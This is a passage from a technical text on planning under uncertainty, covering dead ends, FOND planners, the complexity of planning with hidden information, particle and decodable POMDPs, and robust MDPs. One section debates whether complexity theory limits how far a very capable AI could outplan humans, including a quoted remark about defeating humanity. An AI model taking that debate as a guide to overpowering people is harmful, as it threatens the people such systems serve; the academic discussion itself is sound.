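Little and Thiébaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, worked out which problems require a planner to take probabilities into account. According to a summary in the blog post *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), such a problem has more than one route to the goal and a dead end, a state from which the goal can't be reached. The dead end must be avoidable, in that some choices make it less likely than others. The planner must also be able to choose between the routes, and both the riskier and the safer action could still lead to the goal.

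In their simplest example, someone is stranded on a roof after the ladder has fallen. Calling for help is certain to bring someone to put the ladder back. Climbing down without it carries a 40% chance of a fatal fall, after which replanning cannot help. A planner that keeps only the most likely outcome of each action assumes the climb will succeed and chooses it because it takes fewer steps. FF-Replan's later version makes the same choice because it can pick the outcome in which the person doesn't fall.

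Penalizing unlikely outcomes solves this example but doesn't work in general. Suppose one action succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise changes nothing, while another succeeds with probability 0.7 and is otherwise fatal. A planner that searches for the single most likely path to the goal picks the fatal action, although repeating the harmless one would eventually succeed.

Younes and colleagues included several problems of this kind to identify planners that ignore uncertainty. The table compares the chances of success and also includes the roof example.

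| Problem | Irreversible mishap | Plan that ignores the mishap | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | Fatal fall | 60% | 100% |
| Tireworld | Flat tyre with no spare | 23% | 57% |
| Towers of Hanoise | Dropped disk is lost | 37% | 62% |
| Exploding Blocksworld | Block destroys what is beneath it | 8% at most | 49% |

In Tireworld, a car gets a flat tyre on 15% of its moves. The shortest route takes nine moves, and the chance of completing it without a flat is $0.85^9$, or 23%. The best plan makes detours to pick up spare tyres and can take 17 moves. A planner that ignores the possibility of a flat leaves out these detours, and replanning does not add them. FF-Replan reached the goal in 7 of its 30 attempts, which matches the predicted 23%.

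The competition also had a version of Tireworld in which the driver could call for roadside assistance at a cost of 100. FF-Replan arrived every time in this version, but arriving was not worth the expense. Taking the shortest route and calling for help after every flat had an expected score of −29, while the best strategy, which collects spares and gives up if stranded, scored nearly 45.

Exploding Blocksworld is harder because each block may explode once, with probability 0.3, when the planner puts it down. The usual Blocksworld strategy is to spread all the blocks out on the table first, but with seven blocks this has a 92% chance of destroying the table. The best plan sets off dangerous blocks on top of blocks it doesn't need. FF-Replan succeeded in 3 of 30 attempts, and no other competitor succeeded at all. Planners that represented the risk still failed because they could not search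 far enough to find a plan that avoided it.

Yoon and colleagues suggest a fix for FF-Replan that keeps most of its speed. Before each move, the planner simulates every available action several times, lets FF-Replan continue from each result, and compares the averages. This one-step lookahead lets it recognize some actions that often end in disaster. An early version did much better than plain FF-Replan on the 2006 exploding blocks problems.

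### Recent planners

Planners have become much faster at working out in advance which states are safe. FONDANT, a planner that Aminof and colleagues published in September 2026, works on problems whose actions and goals require certain facts to be true but never require any to be false. A plan that works in one state of such a problem also works in any state where the same facts and some others are true. FONDANT can therefore store only the smallest sets of facts that guarantee success, instead of listing all the states.

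FONDANT solved all 213 problems that had a strong plan, taking at most 12.2 seconds on each. The earlier planners PR2 and FOND-SAT solved 204 and 162 of them within half an hour per problem. For this comparison, however, Aminof and colleagues deleted some outcomes in which an action achieves nothing, such as a failed attempt to change a tyre. With those outcomes left in, none of the 15 air-travel problems had a strong plan, and only 3 of the 15 problems in one tyre domain did.

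When there is no strong plan, FONDANT returns a best-effort policy, which follows a strong plan from any state that has one and otherwise a weak plan if there is one. No other policy succeeds in every case where this one does and in at least one more. But this standard ignores probabilities, so in Tireworld it allows both the route that succeeds 23% of the time and the one that succeeds 57%.

Some tasks have no final goal and only require avoiding failure states. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) describes how to convert these into problems that a strong cyclic planner can solve. The conversion adds an artificial goal that any action in a safe state might reach, and makes every failure state a dead end. A policy that never enters a failure state can always still reach the artificial goal, so it counts as a strong cyclic plan.

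Canonaco and colleagues study the cost of undoing an action. In their example, a shopping program can undo adding an item to a basket in one step. Undoing an order is harder. If the item has already shipped, getting back to a full basket has a cost of at least 12: 10 for the return, 1 for a new search and 1 for adding the item again. The item may also sell out repeatedly before the program can add it, requiring a new search each time, so the worst-case cost has no limit. They suggest that a program could take actions with a low undo cost on its own and ask a person before taking others.

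They tested 1,871 actions from standard planning problems. For 383, they found a way to undo the action with a fixed upper limit on the cost, and for 506 they found a way that relied on retrying. They proved that 158 could not be undone and could not classify most of the others. All but two of the 506 came from a single air-travel domain, so these proportions are a poor guide to how often actions in other domains can be undone.

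## The computational difficulty of planning with hidden information

Conformant Graphplan solved the bomb problem with six packages in under a second, but found no plan once the problem contained two irrelevant unknowns. Computational complexity theory helps determine whether such a failure is due to the program or to the difficulty of the problem itself. It studies how much time or memory the best possible algorithm needs, and how fast this grows as problems get larger.

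The size of a planning problem is the length of its description. A short description can cover a huge number of states, because $n$ yes-or-no facts allow $2^n$ combinations. Theorists group problems into classes by how the required time or memory grows with size:

| Class | Problems in it |
|---|---|
| P | Solvable in time that grows like a fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ |
| NP | A proposed solution takes only that much time to check |
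| PSPACE | Solvable with memory that grows like a fixed power of $n$, however long it takes |
| EXP | Solvable in exponential time, such as $2^n$ |
| EXPSPACE | Solvable with exponential memory |
| 2-EXP | Solvable in doubly exponential time, such as $2^{2^n}$ |

Each class includes all those above it. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

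### Why hidden information makes planning harder

In classical planning, the planner knows the starting state and every action has one outcome. Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a plan exists in this setting is PSPACE-complete. With $n$ true-or-false variables, the shortest plan can have almost $2^n$ steps, but a program can work through it one step at a time, remembering only the current state and the number of steps so far.

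Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, determined the computational complexity of planning when there are several possible starting states and the plan must be certain to succeed. The table combines his results with earlier ones. Each problem in it is complete for the class shown.

| What the planner observes | Actions with one definite outcome | Actions with several possible outcomes |
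|---|---|---|
| The whole state | PSPACE | EXP |
| Nothing | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| Part of the state | EXPSPACE | 2-EXP |

Hidden information makes planning harder because the planner has to reason about belief states, which are sets of possible states, instead of single states. With $n$ true-or-false facts, there can be $2^{2^n}$ belief states, so each additional fact squares their number, and five facts already allow more than 4 billion. Storing one belief state can take $2^n$ bits, one for each state.

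Haslum and Jonsson proved in *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information* that planning without observation is EXPSPACE-complete. Such a plan moves from one belief state to the next without branching and never needs to return to an earlier one, so if any plan exists, there is one with at most $2^{2^n}$ steps. The search needs exponential memory to store the current belief state and a step counter, each of which takes about $2^n$ bits.

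Branching is the other source of difficulty. When actions have several possible outcomes and the planner can observe the state, its plan must cover every outcome, as in AND-OR search. Littman proved in 1997 that this problem is EXP-complete. Exponential time is enough because a program can list all $2^n$ states and work backwards from the goal. If the planner can observe only part of the state, the same procedure has to run over belief states, which takes doubly exponential time.

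When each action has only one possible outcome, planning with partial observation is no harder than planning with no observation. Actions then never increase the number of possible states, and observations only divide those states among the plan's branches. The branches together therefore never contain more possible states than there were at the start.

### The watched cell

These procedures show how much time or memory is enough. Rintanen showed that no algorithm could solve every such problem with much less, by proving that any computation that uses exponential memory can be encoded as a planning problem.

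His proof uses the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine's memory is a tape divided into cells, each of which holds a symbol. At each step, a head reads the symbol in one cell, writes a symbol there, and may move to a neighbouring cell. The machine's internal state may also change. For any such machine with an exponentially long tape, Rintanen constructs a short planning problem that has a conformant plan exactly when the machine accepts its input.

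Rintanen's version keeps track of a single "watched" cell, because the obvious translation, with at least one fact for every cell, would need at least a million facts for a tape with a million cells. For a tape of that size, twenty facts give the watched cell's number, another twenty give the position of the head, and a few more record the symbol in the watched cell and the machine's internal state. The planner doesn't know which cell is watched, so there is a possible starting state for every cell on the tape.

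Each action stands for one step of the machine, such as "read 1, write 0, move right". When the head is on the watched cell, this action is possible only if that cell contains a 1. When the head is elsewhere, it is possible whatever the tape contains.

Suppose the plan includes this action at a point where the machine would read a 0. In one of the possible starting states, the watched cell is the one being read, so the action is impossible there and the plan fails. A conformant plan therefore cannot be wrong about any cell. It succeeds only if it correctly records the whole computation, ending with the machine accepting its input.

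A program that could solve every conformant planning problem could therefore solve every problem in EXPSPACE. The actions in this construction are deterministic, so uncertainty about the starting state alone makes the problem this hard. To extend the proof to 2-EXP, Rintanen lets the plan choose the machine's next move at some steps and leaves it to chance at others. The planner sees which move occurred but still doesn't know which cell is being watched.

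### Probability and certainty

When probabilities matter, the difficulty depends on whether there is a time limit. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis studied problems with a time limit in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987). They measured size by the number of states rather than the number of facts, which makes every problem look easier. By this measure, finding the best policy takes polynomial time for an MDP, but is NP-complete without observations and PSPACE-complete for a POMDP. A plan without observations is only a list of actions, while a POMDP policy may need a different action for each of exponentially many histories.

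Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that even after unlimited computation in advance, there is most likely no efficient way to choose the best actions as they are needed. Zanuttini, Lang and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge-Based Programs as Succinct Policies for Partially Observable Domains*, describe a trade-off between the size of a plan and the time it takes to choose actions from it. A plan that lists an action for every history is quick to use but can be exponentially large. The most compact plan is the description of the problem itself, but choosing each action from it is 2-EXP-hard. They propose a compromise in which the plan's branches depend on what the planner knows. In Minesweeper, for example, the plan is to keep clicking squares that are known to be safe. The player still has to work out which squares are safe, but programs for solving logic problems are often fast enough to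 do this.

Suppose a planner cannot observe anything and there is no time limit. Rintanen credits Madani, Hanks and Condon with proving that no algorithm can always decide whether a plan exists with at least a 90% chance of reaching the goal. A longer plan may have a higher chance of success, and there is no general rule for when to stop looking. The same is true of any threshold strictly between 0 and 1. For example, adding a compulsory first step that reaches the goal 90% of the time turns a question about a 50% chance into one about a 95% chance.

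Requiring a plan to succeed with certainty makes the problem decidable. The plan must work in every possible case, so the planner can ignore how likely each case is and track sets of possible states instead of probability distributions. There are infinitely many distributions but only $2^{2^n}$ sets, so the search must eventually end. However, *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) explains that it is undecidable whether a planner with partial observation can bring the chance of success arbitrarily close to 100%.

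The same contrast applies to costs. Rintanen's later paper *Complexity of Conditional Planning under Partial Observability and Infinite Executions* considers robots that keep working indefinitely. Such a robot might be required to keep the total cost of any ten consecutive actions within a limit. A planner can check this for each possible course of events separately, by storing the last ten costs as part of the state. An average cost depends on the probabilities of all the possible courses of events together, which makes the corresponding POMDP problem undecidable. In this respect, guaranteeing a limit on the worst case is computationally easier than finding the best average, although a plan that stays within the limit may not exist.

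### What this means for a very capable planner

Some writers see these results as a limit on how powerful AI can become. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Walsh (2016) gives computational complexity as one reason to doubt runaway growth in machine intelligence in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, makes the argument more forcefully. Because complexity theory covers every possible algorithm, including any that a superintelligence might invent, Adams concludes that natural hard problems would constrain such a machine just as they constrain people. Adams also suggests using hard problems to build deliberate barriers, as cryptographers do.

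More computing power is of limited help because the number of belief states grows so quickly. If a computer can just manage to list every belief state for five facts, listing them for six in the same time would take a computer about 4 billion times as fast. The difficulty of planning does not depend on the unproved conjecture that P and NP are different. Rintanen notes that EXP is known to contain problems outside P, so no algorithm can solve an EXP-complete problem in polynomial time.

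*Complexity no Bar to AI*, another essay on Gwern Branwen's website, objects that hardness proofs usually concern solving every instance of a problem exactly, including the worst. One of Adams's examples of a hard problem is finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities. According to the essay, programs have solved it exactly for as many as 85,900 cities, and have found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the shortest. Cryptography is a better example for Adams, since cryptographers look for problems that are hard in typical cases too. But spies, according to the essay, often avoid having to solve these problems by stealing keys or tampering with computers during delivery.

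*10 quick takes about AGI*, a post on an online forum, goes further and denies that complexity theory has any practical relevance to the limits of AI. That claim is too strong. The tour of 1.9 million cities was possible because a slightly longer route was acceptable. Rintanen's table covers the problem of deciding whether *any* plan is certain to succeed, and accepting a slow or expensive plan does not make that problem easier. The planner has to give up something else, such as the certainty of success or the ability to solve every instance. This matters for the pessimists' reply because a plan with enough margin may exist without the planner being able to find it.

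How often this happens depends on how the unknowns interact. In Rintanen's construction, one hidden fact can affect the success of every step. Most of the benchmark problems that T0 solved have a small conformant width, so the planner could handle a few unknowns at a time. Haslum and Jonsson show that the complexity of conformant planning drops to PSPACE if every fact is always either known or independent of all the others. A scheme that depends on what several people know about one another would probably not meet this condition.

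Looking only for short plans also makes the problem easier. In *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998) found that the complexity of searching for small plans is no higher than PSPACE, even when outcomes are probabilistic. Haslum and Jonsson found the same upper limit for conformant plans. Such a search can still take exponential time, and it misses any longer solution.

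An anonymous complexity researcher who posts as lazygraduatestudent takes a position between the two sides, arguing that many problems are hard in practice as well as in theory and that AI may never predict chaotic systems very well, but not concluding that AI is harmless. Branwen's essay quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson making a similar point, that robots would only need better rules of thumb than humans have to defeat humanity. People face the same exponential growth, so the balance between opponents is what matters here, as it was in Watts's account of friction.

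### Planning with a sample of possible states

Practical POMDP planners often avoid computing exact belief states by using a sample of possible states, called particles. The planner simulates an action for every particle and gives more weight to those that best fit the next observation.

In the two-road example, the driver could start with 1,000 particles, each an imagined morning, and the short road would be blocked in about 100 of them. If the traffic news then reports a jam, the driver weights each particle by the probability of such a report, which is 0.8 if the road is blocked and 0.1 if it is open. The weights total 80 for the blocked particles and 90 for the open ones, so the estimated chance of a blockage is 80/170, or 47%, which matches the exact calculation. The same procedure works for problems with too many states to list.

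*Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs* (2022) proves that a planner can treat a weighted sample of possible states, called particles, as the state of an ordinary MDP and come close to the best result. The guarantee doesn't depend directly on the number of states or observations, but it does depend indirectly on how informative the observations are, because a very precise observation may fit few of the particles. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) provides guarantees for a planner that gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

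The main weakness of sampling is that the work grows exponentially with the number of steps the planner looks ahead. A planner that considers four actions at each step and samples five results for each has 20 continuations to examine after one step and about 10 trillion after ten. Sampling therefore removes much of the difficulty of having many hidden facts, but long plans remain hard. Looking only one shot ahead, as the pessimists say a pinball player can, avoids this problem only if good short-term choices are enough to reach the goal.

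Simulating a set of particles at every step is also slow. The method in *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) uses particles only for the current belief and looks ahead from individual states. This is faster but adds an error related to QMDP, an older shortcut that assumes the planner will see the true state after its next action.

That assumption can make looking seem pointless. With the 2-minute walk to the bend, the driver's trip averages 13 minutes. Under QMDP, standing still for 1 minute appears to give an average of 12 minutes, because the driver expects to know the state of the road after either action. After that minute, the driver knows no more than before, so the same calculation leads the driver to wait again.

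### When observations are informative enough

Other researchers have looked for types of POMDP that are easier to solve. Asadi and colleagues study those in which, whenever the system enters a state, the planner has a nonzero chance, however small, of learning exactly which state it is. A robot that occasionally gets a reliable position fix is an example. They prove that an algorithm can approximate the best achievable probability of success for these POMDPs in exponential time, even though the general problem is undecidable. In these POMDPs, if policies can bring the chance of success arbitrarily close to 100%, then some policy achieves 100%.

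*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) requires only that each observation allow a reasonable guess at the state, even if the planner is never sure of it. A POMDP is "$\rho$-decodable" if some method of guessing the current state from the latest observation is right with probability at least $\rho$, whatever the true state is. The traffic news example is 0.8-decodable because guessing "blocked" after a report of a jam and "open" otherwise is right 80% of the time when the road is blocked and 90% of the time when it is open.

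If $\rho$ is 0.8, the chance that three guesses in a row are all wrong is at most $0.2^3$, or 0.8%. A correct guess would make everything before it irrelevant, because the future depends only on the current state. The planner doesn't know which guesses were right, but it can keep a probability for how long ago the last correct one occurred. Together with a short record of recent actions and observations, this is enough to approximate the belief state. The resulting algorithm comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best total reward in a time of roughly

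$$\left(\frac{C_1\,A\,O\,S\,H}{\varepsilon}\right)^{C_2 \log(C_3 H/\varepsilon)/\rho}$$

where $A$, $O$ and $S$ are the numbers of actions, observations and states, $H$ is the number of steps, and the $C$s are constants. This growth is called quasipolynomial, which means that it is faster than any fixed power but much slower than exponential.

The result covers several earlier conditions, including one for which Golowich and colleagues found a quasipolynomial algorithm in 2022. It is also easier to apply, because a computer can find the best value of $\rho$ in polynomial time, whereas the corresponding calculation for the 2022 condition is NP-hard. OpenAI's ChatGPT suggested the main proof strategy for a special case, which Dobson and colleagues then generalized.

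A problem in this class can still be far too hard to solve in practice. If $K$ is 1,000, a quasipolynomial quantity such as $K^{\log_2 K}$ is about $10^{30}$, compared with about $10^{301}$ for $2^K$. The formula also depends on the number of individual states, and a problem with 30 independent yes-or-no facts has about a billion of them. There is little room for improvement, because Dobson and colleagues show that a lower limit proved by Golowich and colleagues also applies here. That limit depends on the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time.

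All these results assume that the planner already has a correct model. Learning one by trial and error can take exponentially many attempts. A lock with ten digits that gives no sign until all of them are right could take 10 billion tries, but if it clicked after each correct digit, 100 would be enough. Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, prove that a polynomial number of attempts is enough for "weakly revealing" POMDPs. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (2022) explains that in these POMDPs, no two different probability distributions over the hidden states produce the same pattern of observations, and extends the condition to games with several players. *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023) proves strong lower limits on the number of attempts needed even for these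 POMDPs.

A planner can sometimes make its observations more informative. Branwen's essay gives the example of warehouses with barcodes on the floor, which let robots always know where they are. In Rintanen's table, adding the barcodes moves the problem from the bottom row to the top. But this approach requires control over the surroundings, and in a conflict the opponent has a reason to remove the barcodes or add false ones.

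## Planning against a set of possible models

The planning methods described so far rely on a single model, and their guarantees hold only if that model is right. A driver who has just moved to the area may not know that the short road is blocked one day in ten, but only that the chance is somewhere between 0 and 0.3. A robust Markov decision process, or robust MDP, is built for this situation. In place of one set of transition probabilities it has an uncertainty set, which contains every model the planner considers plausible. The planner scores each policy by its average return under the worst model in the set, and chooses the policy with the best score:

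$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ R(\pi,P)$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, $P$ is a model from the uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, and $R$ is the expected discounted return. The problem resembles a game in which the planner announces a policy and an imaginary opponent then picks the model that is worst for that policy.

A robust planner still scores each plan by its average outcome. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) calls such a planner "risk neutral but ambiguity averse". The planner guards against errors in its estimated probabilities, but not against bad luck when those estimates are correct.

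Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, trace robust MDPs to Satia and Lave, who in 1973 studied MDPs with imprecisely known probabilities. The early methods were slow and often produced overly cautious policies. In 2005 Iyengar, and independently Nilim and El Ghaoui, extended the standard algorithm for MDPs to a large family of uncertainty sets, and Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem widened that family in 2013. Researchers have since applied robust MDPs to medical decisions, hospital management, energy systems and the problem of delaying a nuclear weapons project.

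### The robust Bellman equation

Planners usually solve an ordinary MDP with the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. It sets the value of a state equal to the immediate reward from the best action plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible outcomes. The robust version adds a minimum over the plausible probabilities:

$$v(s)=\max_{a}\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\bigr]$$

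The set $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ contains the plausible probabilities for what happens after action $a$ in state $s$. In the two-road example, nothing follows the trip, so only the travel time counts. The short road's average travel time is still $10+50p$ minutes, so its worst case occurs at the largest blockage probability $p$ in the set.

| Chance of a blockage | Short road, worst average | Long road | Robust choice |
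|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.1 | 15 min | 20 min | Short road |
| From 0.05 to 0.15 | 17.5 min | 20 min | Short road |
| From 0 to 0.3 | 25 min | 20 min | Long road |

The driver's best single estimate could be 0.1 in all three rows. The choice changes when the top of the range passes 0.2, and the bottom of the range makes no difference. A robust planner therefore isn't always cautious, and accepts the extra 5 minutes on the long road only if its uncertainty set is large enough. With the range from 0.05 to 0.15 it takes the short road, and the trip then takes 60 minutes on up to 15% of days.

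For problems with many steps, the planner can start with any guess at the values, put it into the right-hand side of the equation, and repeat with the result. Grand-Clément shows that each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, 22 rounds are enough to cut that error to a tenth of its starting size.

### Choosing the worst case separately in each state

The equation works only if the opponent can pick the worst probabilities in one state without affecting which probabilities it can pick in the others. Uncertainty sets with this property are called rectangular because, in a rectangle with horizontal and vertical sides, any allowed horizontal position can be paired with any allowed vertical position.

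Rectangularity greatly reduces computation. Suppose a route has ten junctions, with two plausible traffic models at each. There are $2^{10}$ = 1,024 combinations, but if the set is rectangular, the planner only has to compare the two models at each junction, or 20 in all. Grand-Clément shows that, with a rectangular set, finding the worst case for a fixed policy amounts to solving an ordinary MDP in which the opponent's actions are choices of probabilities.

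The property has two versions. In an sa-rectangular set, which the equation above assumes, the opponent chooses separately for every state and action. In an s-rectangular set, the opponent chooses separately for every state, but its choices for different actions in the same state can be linked. Ou and Bi explain the difference by the order of moves. The opponent in effect sees the planner's action before choosing the probabilities when the set is sa-rectangular, but has to choose them before seeing the action when the set is s-rectangular.

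Suppose there are two short roads as well as the long one. Each short road is blocked with probability at least 0.1, and the opponent can add up to 0.15 to these chances.

- If the opponent can add 0.15 to each road separately, both short roads have a worst average of 22.5 minutes, so the driver takes the long road.
- If the opponent has only 0.15 to divide between the two, the driver can toss a coin to choose a short road. The average is then at most 18.75 minutes however the opponent divides it, so the driver no longer needs the long road.

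The coin toss helps because the opponent can't know which road to make worse. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomize, but an s-rectangular robust MDP may not. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the optimal policy chooses the first action with probability $\sqrt{3}-1$, or about 73%.

### Why rectangular sets are pessimistic

Rectangularity lets every state have its worst case at the same time, even if those worst cases could never occur together. Suppose the driver passes two junctions in a row, each with a short and a long road, and a repair crew is working on one of the two short roads. If the chance of a blockage is $p$ on the first short road, it is $0.3-p$ on the second. The driver doesn't know $p$, but the two short roads take an average of $20+50\times0.3=35$ minutes in total for any $p$, while the two long roads take 40.

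A rectangular set can't express this link. The smallest one that covers all the possibilities also includes a case that can't occur, in which the chance is 0.3 on both roads. That case gives the two short roads a worst-case average of 50 minutes, so the robust planner takes both long roads and loses 5 minutes under every model that could be true.

Separate worst cases are also unlikely to coincide by chance. Suppose the driver has estimated ten blockage probabilities independently, and each has a 2.5% chance of lying above the top of its range. The chance that all ten do is about one in $10^{16}$. But if a single storm could block all ten roads, it would be reasonable to assume that they will be blocked together. Whether a rectangular set is too pessimistic therefore depends on what causes the blockages.

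### Linked states and NP-hardness

The obvious remedy is an uncertainty set that includes the links between states. In general, this makes the problem NP-hard. Ou and Bi credit the proofs to Bagnell and colleagues in 2001 and to Wiesemann and colleagues in 2013. Even calculating the worst-case return of a given policy is NP-hard.

Grand-Clément's proof, adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors, uses a traveller who makes no decisions. The traveller starts at home, moves between towns along one-way roads, and earns a reward of 1 for each day spent at home. The opponent chooses the probabilities of moving from town to town and wants to keep the traveller away for as long as possible. These choices are linked across towns, because the probabilities of moving to any given town from all the towns with roads to it must add up to 1.

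This rule prevents the opponent from sending the traveller away to shuttle between two distant towns for ever, because home has to receive its share of arrivals. The best the opponent can hope for is a tour that visits every other town exactly once before returning home. If there are $n$ towns and such a tour exists, the return is

$$1+\gamma^{n}+\gamma^{2n}+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma^{n}}$$

and if there is no such tour, the return is always higher. With four towns and $\gamma=0.9$, a full tour gives 2.91, while a loop of three towns gives 3.69. Anyone who could calculate the worst case could therefore find out whether a network of roads has a full tour, and that question is a standard NP-complete problem. Without the linking rule, the opponent could choose each town's probabilities separately and the calculation would be easy.

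### Allowing some links

Researchers have looked for sets that allow some links but keep the problem tractable. In 2012, Mannor, Mebel and Xu proposed a rule they called "lightning does not strike twice", which limits how many times the world can depart from the nominal model.

Suppose a route has ten junctions, and the chance of a blockage on each short road is 0.1 in the nominal model but could be as high as 0.3. The ten long roads take 200 minutes. If at most $k$ of the short roads depart from the nominal model, the ten short roads take at most $150+10k$ minutes on average. When $k$ is 3, this bound is 180 minutes, so the driver takes the short roads. A rectangular set allows all ten to depart, which raises the bound to 250 minutes, so the driver takes the long roads. The short roads have the better guarantee whenever $k$ is less than 5.

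The same researchers generalized this idea in 2016 to k-rectangular sets. In these sets, whatever the opponent has chosen in some states, its options in the rest form one of at most $k$ possible sets. A limit of three departures gives $k = 4$, because three, two, one or none may remain. The planner can handle this by adding a counter to the state, so its policy depends on what has gone wrong so far.

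Another approach assumes that a few shared factors, such as the weather or holiday traffic, determine the probabilities in every state. The resulting sets of models, called r-rectangular, offer less beyond rectangular sets than they seem to. *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) proves that when rewards don't depend on the next state, an r-rectangular set gives every fixed policy the same worst-case score as a suitable rectangular set. This is the case in which the Bellman approach works for r-rectangular sets.

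They also prove that s-rectangular and sa-rectangular sets are the only ones for which the Bellman approach works whatever the rewards are. Making a planner less pessimistic by linking states therefore requires a compromise, such as keeping a larger record of the past, relying on a special structure or accepting an approximate answer.

### What a planner gains by learning

All the robust policies so far have treated the uncertainty as permanent. But a driver who uses the same road every day soon learns how often it is blocked. An example in Grand-Clément's notes of November 2026 shows how much such learning can matter.

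This example builds on the earlier choice between two actions. One leads to a good state with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$, and otherwise each leads to a bad state. Now $p$ is either 0 or 1, so one action always leads to the good state and the other never does, but the planner doesn't know which. The good state gives a reward of 1 and the bad state gives nothing. From either state, the planner returns to the start and chooses again.

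With a discount factor of 0.9, a planner that knew the right action would earn

$$0.9+0.9^3+0.9^5+\dots=\frac{0.9}{1-0.81}\approx4.74$$

A fixed policy has to use the same rule at every visit. If it always chooses the same action, it may earn nothing. The best it can do is toss a coin each time, which guarantees half the maximum, or 2.37. A planner that learns needs to toss a coin only once. If it reaches the good state, it repeats the action forever, and if not, it switches to the other one. It loses only half of the first reward, or 0.45, so it guarantees 4.29.

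| Policy | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|
| Always the same action | 0 |
| Coin toss at every visit | 2.37 |
| Coin toss once, then learn | 4.29 |
| Right action known in advance | 4.74 |

The coin-tossing policy falls 2.37 short of the maximum, and learning recovers 81% of that loss. Much of the loss that seems to come from robustness is therefore due here to not learning. This supports the pessimists' reply to the friction argument, because a planner that can learn as it goes needs less margin.

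Learning does well in this example partly because the first mistake does little damage. If the bad state were a dead end, the learning policy would have an even chance of ending there on its first move, and its guarantee would fall from 4.29 to 2.37. Learning also benefits from the fact that $p$ never changes. If $p$ could switch between 0 and 1 before each visit, the first result would give no information about the next, and the planner could do no better than toss a coin every time.

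The example also has only two possible models, and one observation tells them apart. If $p$ could be anything from 0 to 1, it might be 0.5. Both actions would then succeed half the time, and no policy could earn more than 2.37 on average. Grand-Clément proves more generally that if an s-rectangular set is convex, meaning that it includes every mixture of the models in it, some fixed policy has the best possible guarantee, and learning can't improve on that guarantee.

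Learning can still increase the planner's actual reward. Suppose $p$ can be anything from 0 to 1 and its true value is 0.9. Tossing a coin at every visit earns 2.37, as it does for every other value of $p$. The learning policy, which tosses once and then stays or switches, earns about 3.60. It earns more than the coin-tossing policy for every $p$ except 0.5, where they earn the same. But both have the same worst case, so they score equally under the robust objective.

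Finding the best way to learn can also be very hard. The true model is a kind of hidden state, so the planner faces some of the difficulties of a POMDP. Grand-Clément notes that finding the policy with the best guarantee against even two models is NP-hard in general.

### Building the set from data

The size of the uncertainty set determines the planner's safety margin, so it matters how the set is chosen. Usually, the planner estimates each probability from past observations and includes every model close enough to those estimates.

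Using the estimates alone is risky because of what Ou and Bi, following Smith and Winkler, call the optimizer's curse. A planner that picks the best-looking of many options tends to pick one whose estimate was too favourable. Suppose there are ten short roads, each blocked one day in ten, and the driver has watched each for 20 mornings. There is a 73% chance that at least one was never blocked in that time. The driver would expect that road to take 10 minutes every day, but it averages 15. In a problem with many steps, such errors can affect one decision after another.

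A confidence interval corrects for this by accounting for the amount of data. The table uses the 95% Wilson interval, a standard method.

| Record of one short road | Plausible chance of a blockage | Worst average | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked on 2 of 20 mornings | 0.03 to 0.30 | 25 min | Long road |
| Blocked on 10 of 100 mornings | 0.06 to 0.17 | 18.7 min | Short road |

The estimate is 0.1 in both cases, but with the longer record the driver doesn't need to take the long road. Here too, more information reduces the need for a safety margin. But a driver who always takes the long road and never hears about the short one will never have more than the original 20 mornings of data.

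When an action has many possible outcomes, defining the set requires a more general measure of closeness. Ou and Bi divide the methods into those that limit the unknown parameters directly, those that limit averages and similar statistics, and those that limit the overall distance from the estimate. A simple distance is total variation, the amount of probability that must move between outcomes to turn one distribution into the other. With a limit of 0.05, the opponent can move 5% of the probability from the best outcomes to the worst.

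If the method of building the set captures the true model 95% of the time, the policy's true average return has at least a 95% chance of being no worse than its calculated worst case. This probability is over the data the planner might have collected, some of which would be misleading, and the return is an average over many trips, so the guarantee doesn't mean that 95% of trips will go well. It also doesn't cover changes in the world since the planner collected the data.

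Models with more estimated probabilities need wider intervals to get the same guarantee. If a model has 100 independently estimated probabilities, each with a 95% interval, the chance that all 100 intervals contain the true values is 0.6%. To be 95% sure that they all do, the planner can use 99.95% intervals, which are roughly 1.8 times as wide. This is safe but can be more cautious than necessary, because a policy can still achieve its guaranteed return when some of the true values lie outside their intervals.

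### Faster algorithms

Solving the robust Bellman equation for an s-rectangular set used to require a general-purpose optimization program at every step. Ho and colleagues replace this with a series of much simpler problems. For each action, their algorithm calculates the smallest change to the estimated probabilities that would lower the action's value to a given target. It then adds up these changes and compares the total with the amount the set allows.

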